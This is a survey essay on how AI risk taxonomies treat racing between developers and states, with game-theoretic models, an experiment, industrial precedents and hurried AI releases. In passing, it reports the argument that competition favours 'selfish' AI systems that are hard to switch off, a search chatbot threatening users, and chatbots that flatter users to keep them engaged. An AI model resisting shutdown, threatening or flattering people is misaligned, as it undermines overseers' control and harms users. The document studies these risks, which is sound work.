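Critch and Krueger call for measures to reduce competing teams' incentives to take unacceptable risks, without specifying any. That is understandable in a research agenda for computer scientists, but it shows that a taxonomy can list racing and still offer little guidance on how to deal with it.

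They also show that developers can fail to coordinate without racing. In their example, Group A deploys a powerful AI system that lacks one key ability. Group B independently releases an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system finds and uses to gain the missing ability. This could happen even if neither group hurried, and slowing both down would not necessarily have helped.

### Sorting by accountability

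By June 2023 Critch had co-written a second taxonomy, this time without a heading for racing. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, again used a series of yes-or-no questions about an AI system's creators, but applied them to any harm on the scale of a whole society and left out the second tier. Their questions concern accountability, and the answers lead to six types of risk:

1. *Diffusion of responsibility*: no single group is mainly accountable for the technology.
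2. *Bigger than expected*: the creators did not expect a major effect on society.
3. *Worse than expected*: they expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
4. *Willful indifference*: they anticipated harm and allowed it as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.
5. *Criminal weaponization*: they intended harm and were not acting for a state.
6. *State weaponization*: they intended harm and were acting for a state.

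The method comes from fault tree analysis, which engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case does not make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. They chose accountability because it helps show where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

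Competition appears mainly in a story about the first type. Companies adopt AI software that can do managers' jobs, and later almost everyone else's. Firms that keep human workers fall behind and either fail or automate. Automated firms are faster, so they increasingly trade with one another, and eventually they form a "production web" that no longer needs people as workers or customers. By the time people realize that the web is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on it too much to stop it easily.

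The companies in this story compete by using AI, and the story would be much the same if the AI's developers had not rushed. Critch and Russell propose remedies suited to competition between companies that use AI. They want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and one or more institutions to monitor how automated systems interact worldwide. They also suggest that companies could report their use of computing power in an auditable form.

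TASRA does cover a developer's own conduct. Suppose the shortened evaluation described earlier had led to society-wide harm. The case would probably count as "worse than expected" if the managers had expected no substantial risk, but it would count as "willful indifference" if they had anticipated the harm and released the model anyway. The attack itself might belong under the fifth type, where Critch and Russell also discuss criminals who repurpose other people's AI. The rival's launch would not change any of these classifications.

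Critch's two taxonomies help explain why developers leave racing out. Critch co-wrote one taxonomy with a heading for racing and one without, and no company's reputation was at stake in either. The change of method is a more likely explanation than self-interest, because a tree that assigns each harm to one type has no natural place for a condition that contributes to several. This is a single case, and the two taxonomies also had different co-authors and purposes, but it shows that a taxonomy can omit racing because of how it sorts harms, even when self-interest plays no part.

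### One of four sources of catastrophe

Later in June 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives racing more prominence than the other taxonomies do. Each of its four categories has a different kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional, an AI race is "environmental/structural", organizational risks are accidental, and the danger from rogue AIs is internal to the systems. It defines an AI race as "competitive pressures that could drive us to deploy AIs in unsafe ways", even though unsafe deployment is in nobody's interest.

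Google DeepMind's four risk areas, published two years after Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy, are similar to its four categories. Misuse matches malicious use, and misalignment matches rogue AIs. Structural risks roughly match the structural cause, and mistakes roughly match the accidental cause. However, Hendrycks and colleagues use competition as the structural cause, which is missing from Google DeepMind's examples. They also trace accidents to how organizations work.

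The military half of the AI-race category covers autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and automated command. An army that lets AI systems choose targets or retaliate can act faster than one that waits for human decisions, which pressures its opponents to do the same. A false alarm could then start a "flash war", in which automated attacks and counterattacks happen too fast for anyone to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. An AI system in his position might have passed the warning on or acted on it.

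To explain why leaders might accept such dangers, they use a hypothetical example in which giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. A leader who weighs only these two outcomes will choose autonomy if defeat seems more than about a tenth as bad as losing control. If the enemy does the same and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%, and neither side has gained much of an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that officials in a race between the United States and China might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

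The corporate half has two parts. Companies that follow rigorous safety procedures release their products later and may lose to those that don't, a claim Hendrycks and colleagues support with examples from other industries. Companies also replace their workers with AI because competitors that have already done so are cheaper and faster. This could cause mass unemployment, and people who no longer need skills or knowledge might gradually come to depend on AI systems for everything.

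Hendrycks and colleagues also describe both halves as part of an evolutionary process. They argue that natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that they pass on their characteristics, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many different ones, base the next generation on the most successful, and imitate their rivals' successes. Competition could then favour "selfish" systems, which gain influence at people's expense whether or not they intend to. For example, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to stay in use.

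One objection is that people choose which systems to copy, as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and could reject the selfish ones. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that companies under competitive pressure choose the systems that perform best, and that some competitor will accept a selfish system if rejecting it is a disadvantage. This is plausible where there are many competitors and weak rules, but less convincing where a regulator can keep a product off the market.

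Only a small part of this category concerns developers rushing to release models. Armies that automate their weapons and firms that automate their offices are mostly users of AI, and they could race each other even if one very careful company had built all their systems. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a failure to coordinate and stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They give no probabilities, and their claim covers races to use AI as well as races to develop it, so it is not an estimate of the danger from rushed model releases.

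Their suggestions are just as broad. Regulation would hold all developers to common safety standards, and companies would have to document their training data. People would keep control of important decisions, especially whether to launch nuclear weapons, and AI would help defend against cyberattacks. International agreements, ideally verifiable and enforceable, would let countries keep high standards with less fear that others would undercut them. Governments might eventually need to control general-purpose AI directly, perhaps through a joint project like the particle physics laboratory CERN.

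*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a later textbook by Hendrycks, keeps all four categories from the overview and describes the AI race in the same words. The only notable change is in the description of rogue AIs, from "far more intelligent than humans" to systems that may outperform humans in many tasks.

### Separate lists for risks and their sources

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) collected risk categories from other academics' work. Their search found 1,781 documents, of which they kept 86 after removing duplicates and screening the rest. They used the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which they read as covering large-scale threats to society. They listed 13 categories of risk, such as "Democracy", "Economy" and "Control", and 50 sources of risk, meaning factors that cause or contribute to the harm.

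Racing is mostly on the second list, where three entries concern competition:

- "Dangerous development races", in which competitive pressure leads to neglect of safety measures
- "Geopolitical competition for superiority", in which nations' rivalry over AI raises global tensions
- "Winner-take-all dynamics", in which a few organizations gain large economic and security advantages.

Uuk and colleagues cite the Center for AI Safety's overview on the harms that a race to the bottom could cause, but they classify the race as a source of risk, whereas the overview makes it a category of risk. "Arms races" also appears in their description of the "Security" risk, so competition between nations is both a source and a risk in their scheme. This may reflect a real difference, because an arms race can lead to war even if every weapon works as intended, while a race between companies does harm mainly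 through the products they release.

Uuk and colleagues wrote their list of risk sources to support the AI Act, but it goes further than the Act's own list. By their summary, the Act's list includes a model's capabilities, its reach and the way its developer releases it, but not competition. Their list includes racing between developers, even though one co-author, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, gave Google Research as an affiliation.

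Racing's inclusion among the 50 sources of risk is only weak evidence that academics consider it important. The other sources range from biased training data to AI's energy use, and the list is alphabetical. Uuk and colleagues say that they took no position on how plausible or important any entry is, and that this first version rests on a rapid review of the papers. They also propose no remedy for racing.

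In November 2024, the OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, a report informed by its Expert Group on AI Futures. It names ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The OECD's summary post, *AI's potential futures*, lists "competitive race dynamics" third among the risks, after cyberattacks and disinformation. The post warns that companies and countries may put speed before safety and deploy systems without adequate testing.

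The OECD chose its ten risks for their importance to policymakers and did not sort them by a single rule, so the list includes both misaligned objectives, which are a property of AI systems, and governments' inability to keep up with technology. The post describes the opacity of AI systems as a cross-cutting risk that can make many others worse. That description would also fit racing, but the post does not apply it there. The list is therefore a poor guide to whether racing is a risk or a cause of other risks. It does include a policy specifically for racing, which is for governments to agree on global safety standards so that competition does not encourage unsafe practices.

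### Amplifiers and market failures

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a September 2025 textbook chapter by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, returns to a short list of categories and sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible. People are responsible for misuse and AI systems for misalignment, while systemic risks emerge from how AI interacts with society, without any single actor intending them. A separate scale measures severity, from harm to individuals to the permanent loss of humanity's future.

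Racing belongs to neither scale. It is one of five "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and the unpredictability of AI progress. Grey and Segerie explain how it amplifies each category:

- For misuse, it puts powerful capabilities into the hands of malicious people before developers have security measures in place.
- For misalignment, it leaves less time for research and testing, so that flawed systems are more likely to reach users.
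- For systemic risks, it speeds the adoption of AI in critical infrastructure before society can adapt.

This works much like Critch and Krueger's second tier, but it also includes harms less extreme than extinction. The three categories are also close to Google DeepMind's risk areas, except that they leave out mistakes. A developer could therefore keep its existing risk categories and add a second list of conditions that make those risks worse. OpenAI's "Research Categories" are already such a list, though they cover only models.

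Some of the listed amplifiers can evidently also cause harm directly. Grey and Segerie define accidents as unintentional failures in which AI systems cause harm, which makes an accident a harm in itself rather than a condition that worsens others. Indifference, where a company knowingly accepts a danger for profit, closely resembles one of Critch and Russell's six main types of risk.

Grey and Segerie also ask why some industries compete hard without a race to the bottom. Drug companies want to be first to market, but regulators require extensive testing before approval, and a company that sells a harmful medicine faces lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Doctors, patients and insurers also prefer medicines with a good safety record. Together these pressures raise the minimum standard that companies must meet. AI developers mostly lacked such constraints in 2025, and Grey and Segerie propose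 stronger regulation and liability as the remedy.

The example suggests that competition is dangerous only when companies can gain an advantage by neglecting safety. But the same chapter also cites OxyContin, a painkiller that regulators had approved and that its makers kept marketing aggressively after learning it was addictive. Testing before release can evidently prevent some kinds of haste, but it doesn't stop a company from ignoring what it learns later. The remedies for racing may therefore not be enough to deal with companies that are indifferent to harm.

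The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its glossary defines systemic risk broadly enough to include a race between developers, but the chapter on systemic risks covers only the labour market and human autonomy. Racing may be missing because Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and racing is something developers do rather than a capability of AI.

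Bengio and colleagues instead list competition in the chapter on risk management, as one of ten challenges that make AI risks hard to assess and control. They group these challenges into four types: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and others lack, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. They class competition as a market failure. Companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against those that prioritize speed, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Countries face a similar choice, particularly if they believe others are not taking comparable precautions.

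The group also includes a problem that has little to do with competition. When somebody uses AI to make sexual images of a person without consent, much of the harm falls on the victim, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. A monopolist would have the same weak incentive, so slowing a race would not solve this problem. Clear liability might reduce both this problem and racing by making unsafe releases more expensive for developers.

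Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence of how well these work in the long term. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the report, but the writing team kept control of its content. The companies' role as reviewers is not evidence that they influenced where the report placed competition, and openly discussing competition as a market weakness hardly protects them.

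### Companies, states and remedies

Most of these taxonomies mention both companies and states. So does the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose definition of competitive dynamics, reproduced in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers developers and "state-like actors". Grouping them makes sense if the mechanism is the same, but it hides an important difference in the available remedies. A government can require every company in its territory to meet the same safety standard, but no authority can impose one on every government.

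The race between states and the race between companies also affect each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue that regulation could make a country fall behind its competitors. Rivalry between states can therefore block laws that would restrain rivalry between companies. It may also make governments more secretive and less willing to cooperate on safety research. International agreements could help, but Bengio and colleagues warn that they also have drawbacks, including long negotiations and less freedom for countries to experiment with their own rules. Among the taxonomies, only Uuk and colleagues' lists the two races separately, and it includes no recommendations for either.

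Remedies for racing can also conflict with remedies for other risks on the same list. The OECD wants governments to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, partly by ensuring fair competition, but more competitors might mean more pressure to hurry. Governments might reconcile these aims as they do in the drug industry, by allowing as many competitors as the market will support but requiring all of them to pass the same tests. This requires tests that work, and Bengio and colleagues report that current evaluations do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release.

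| Taxonomy | Where racing sits | Who races | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Second tier: a social condition that makes other risks more likely | Two development teams | Weaker incentives to take safety risks |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | No entry; competition contributes to one of six types | Mainly companies that use AI | Regulation and global oversight of automated systems |
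| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Top-level category | Companies and states | Regulation, international agreements, possibly public control |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Source of risk; "arms races" also appears within a risk category | Developers and states, listed separately | None |
| OECD, 2024 | Top-level category | Companies and countries | Global safety standards |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | Amplifier | Mainly companies | Regulation and liability |
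| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Obstacle to risk management, under market failures | Companies and countries | None, as the report makes no recommendations |

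## How is racing supposed to make AI less safe, and what is the evidence?

Most taxonomies that include racing explain the danger briefly: developers in a hurry take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this idea mathematically ten years before Hendrycks and colleagues made the AI race a category. In the model, a developer that wants to avoid a disaster will still choose to risk one under certain conditions. The evidence on whether AI companies meet those conditions comes from an experiment, older industries and a handful of AI releases.

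### A model in which teams trade safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards its rivals. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

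Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by undercutting the leader, which means choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader has chosen s, the second team has two options:

- It can undercut. It then wins with a safety level just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is just below s − Δ.
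- It can hold back. The leader then wins and succeeds with probability s, which gives the second team an expected payoff of s(1 − e).

A rival gains by undercutting the leader if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being undercut, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level (s) of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose s = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win, for an expected payoff of slightly less than 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it doesn't cut its safety that far. In both cases the more capable team wins, as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions, and it takes the risk only to stop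 its rival from overtaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows any capability, including its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster if capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
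| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity between teams increases the danger here, and so does adding teams, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so if capability matters enough, adding teams makes it less likely that a risk-taker wins.

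Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how information affects safety in their model. Teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions. But full information isn't always the most dangerous case. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities only go up to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows the other's.

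These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, giving up one unit of safety always adds one unit of speed, so the danger is greatest when winning depends little on skill and a lot on cutting precautions. Only the first team to finish gets to build its AI, so there is no market for a safer product that arrives later. No customers, courts or regulators punish recklessness. Each team sets its safety level without being able to negotiate with its rivals or watch what they do next. The link between fewer precautions and more disasters is also an assumption, so the model isn't evidence for it.

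### Less time for safety research

Racing could also do harm even if no developer skipped a precaution, because dangerous systems might arrive before researchers had learned to control them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes this argument, and Gan (2026) quantifies it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Safety knowledge accumulates, and one year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. When they race, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all followed the same rule on how much computing power goes into research, this would take 69 months, and the chance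 of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed. Gan also tries to separate two reasons for hurrying: a laboratory gains from beating its rivals, and it ignores most of the danger that its speed creates for them. On average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The rest comes from harm that falls on others, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a market failure separate from competition. If Gan is right, a taxonomy's racing category would cover only part of why developers go too fast.

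In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) agree with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that this happens because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This may help explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

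### Can rivals see each other slow down?

Information about rivals has a different effect in models where companies can observe and respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that would each prefer to stop if, and only if, the other stopped too. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop before a definite point. If there is a long enough delay before each finds out, they may never stop, because a firm that stopped first would fall too far behind before its rival followed.

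Two chief executives have expressed roughly this preference. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, firms race when the risk of disaster is low and restrain themselves without government intervention when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices.

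Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, whereas here it mostly makes them safer. The difference is probably timing, because a team that chooses its safety level once can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to cut, while a firm that can keep adjusting can also use it to check that the rival is holding back. AI companies are closer to the second case, since they release models repeatedly and can change their plans. They also hide things. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that companies already sometimes use advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them.

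Transparency can still backfire. *Racing to Ruin* also considers the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

### An experiment with 340 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing with one other participant. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know which round would be the last.

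If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

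| Maximum setback risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after round one | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 units |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 units |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 units |

Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each over nine rounds. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe would therefore do slightly better than that. In the 90% group they would do much worse, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

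Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. People in the 90% group were no more careful than people in the 60% group (a standardized difference, Cohen's d, of −0.03). Those who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10% group after participants had not behaved as predicted. That group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, with differences of 0.34 and 0.32 that were only just statistically significant.

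The findings about competition come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern is that people copied their opponents. Participants who had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just played Unsafe. But in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the ratio drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

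The evidence is weaker for the title's suggestion that falling behind makes people reckless. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a participant's lead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. If a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates instead showed leaders as slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

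The experiment also had no comparison group that played without a rival. Unsafe paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, so some participants might have chosen it even without a race. The results therefore can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

Applying these results to companies requires further caution. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, but much of the damage from an AI company's setback can fall on others, so the company has less reason to be careful. On the other hand, companies answer to regulators and have their reputations and far more than £2 at stake. There are also more than two companies, and they can't see each other's safety choices after every round as the participants could. They might therefore copy each other less, or they might copy what they only suspect their rivals are doing.

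### Cars, aircraft and a pesticide plant

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition has contributed to industrial disasters, citing the Boeing 737 MAX, the Ford Pinto and the gas leak at Bhopal. Some of these cases support the argument much more strongly than others.

Boeing is the best example. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had developed the plane to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and Hendrycks and colleagues blame the crashes on inadequate testing and pilot training for a new flight-control system. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached a broadly similar view after an 18-month investigation, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the new Airbus, according to The Hill's *House report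 rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*. Representative Rick Larsen told reporters that managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

The committee's staff also blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of transparency and grossly insufficient oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. Airbus was in the same race, so rivalry can't by itself explain why Boeing concealed problems. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes the staff's finding about financial pressure, partly because they relied on a newspaper article for it. Competition probably helped cause the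 crashes, but better oversight might well have prevented them without slowing the race.

There is better evidence that Ford rushed the Pinto than that the car caused unusual harm. Ford was losing sales to imported cars and planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. It put the fuel tank near the rear bumper, where the tank could explode in a collision. People died in the resulting fires, and a jury held Ford liable.

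Sources disagree about how dangerous the Pinto was compared with other cars. The Autopian, a car website, contrasts a widely repeated estimate of 500 to 900 burn deaths with government figures for 1975 and 1976, which put the Pinto's overall death rate per million vehicles at about average for a small car. That rate covers every kind of crash, so it could hide a fault that mattered only in rear-end collisions. It does suggest that hurrying did not make the Pinto much deadlier overall than its competitors, although competition might have kept safety standards low for all of them.

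Bhopal is the weakest example of harm from racing. In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in India run by a subsidiary of Union Carbide, killing thousands and injuring up to half a million people. The company had neglected maintenance and staff training as its profits fell. Hendrycks and colleagues say people often attribute this to competitive pressure, but they don't identify a rival product or a deadline. A company may cut costs because competitors are cheaper, demand has fallen or it is badly run, and none of these requires it to develop anything faster.

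All three cases are also after-the-fact explanations of disasters. A fairer test would compare hurried and unhurried projects in the same industry, including hurried ones that turned out well.

### Hurried AI releases

Showing that racing caused harm in AI would require evidence that a developer hurried because of a rival, that it did less safety work as a result, and that the missing work would have prevented the harm. Public evidence is much stronger for the first point than for the last.

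In an early example, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today" when the company launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, and promised to move fast. Hendrycks and colleagues also quote an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot was threatening users. This is good evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry and that its chatbot had a fault, but it doesn't show that Microsoft had dropped a test that would have found the fault.

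In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek by saying that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He also called the competition "invigorating", a remark cited in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. His response is evidence that competition led OpenAI to hurry, but not that OpenAI shortened its tests.

The evidence about testing time is more direct. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, and people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.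 Both accounts could be true, since faster methods can replace some tests while others still get too little time.

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is probably the best-documented case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a Washington Post report from that July, in which employees said OpenAI had "failed" the first test of its promise to make AI safe. Members of the safety team told the Post they had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

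In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint connected his death to this haste, alleging that the company had moved the launch forward to beat a Google announcement by one day and had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

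The Post's reporting supports the claim that OpenAI hurried, but more evidence is needed to show that the hurry caused the harm. The tests that employees described to the Post concerned catastrophic dangers, and even a complete set might not have shown how the model would respond to a distressed teenager over many months. The Raines would need to show that OpenAI had planned or should have planned a test for that, and would have acted on the result. Competition may also have contributed without causing haste, since a company could try to win customers by designing a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear to keep them engaged. An expert commenting in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls competition a major factor in such chatbots.

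Companies have released some products slowly despite competition. OpenAI kept Voice Engine, its system for imitating voices, in internal use for more than a year before a public release. But such delays are not always a sign of caution. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a race could lead companies to stop releasing their best systems and use them internally to get ahead. Release dates would then be a weaker measure of how fast a company was developing AI.

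### When competition rewards caution

Competition can also make products safer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that it does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change what companies gain from cutting corners. For example, a business that uses AI agents to handle its accounts has good reason to pay more for a reliable one. If customers can tell which product is more reliable, a developer that spends longer on testing may win sales from a faster rival.

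There is a precedent in computer security. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), practitioners used to rush out systems and encryption methods that later proved to have serious flaws. Over time, repeated failures taught them to see systems as unreliable unless they had been tested extensively, and slower development began to help make products competitive. Learning this way would be unacceptable where a failure could be catastrophic.

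Customers will notice if a model invents facts or crashes, but they can't easily tell whether it would help someone else build a weapon, and they would bear only a small part of the harm if it did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a less extreme example, in which healthy competition among online platforms did not prevent the spread of recommendation algorithms and addictive content. Competition for reliability therefore seems most likely to reduce everyday failures and least likely to reduce the large-scale harms that most worry those who list racing as a source of risk.

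Liability could deter some of these harms, but many AI companies run at enormous losses, and a company that might fail anyway has less to fear from a huge claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore considers requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks, so that insurers would demand minimum safeguards from every developer.

A company might also persuade its rivals to be more careful by setting an example. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, however, when one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way, and under some ways of dividing the prize they may not slow at all.

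## What counts as organizational failure, and why do some taxonomies give it a category?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the category "organizational risks" for accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them. A developer might leak a dangerous model, let somebody steal it, spend too little on safety research, or silence employees who raise concerns.

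One example comes from OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to give helpful, uplifting responses. While tidying the code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the training encouraged what it should have discouraged. The model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight and nobody halted it, which makes the incident a failure of supervision as well as a technical mistake.

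### Why accidents are hard to avoid

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even well-run organizations can't rule out accidents, partly because the components of a complex system can affect one another in unplanned ways. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of certain valves, so the operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed.

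New abilities can also surprise experts. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and four years later he oversaw the first reactor. Developers have had similar trouble predicting what a larger language model will be able to do, which makes it hard to prepare safeguards in time. Some flaws also stay hidden for years. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than people do, had a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. A few months without incident after a release are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

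Because they expect some accidents whatever a developer does, Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to concentrate on keeping small accidents from growing into catastrophes.

### Safety culture and layers of defence

Safety culture, as Hendrycks and colleagues use the term, includes both having written procedures and staff taking them seriously. According to Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, the US Air Force kept the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, which made the locks nearly useless.

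Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a "questioning attitude", in which staff keep looking for discrepancies that could lead to mistakes. They also recommend a "security mindset", which means asking how an attacker could make a system fail instead of whether it works on an average day. Too many warnings can do harm, however, because people who constantly hear alarms stop reacting to them.

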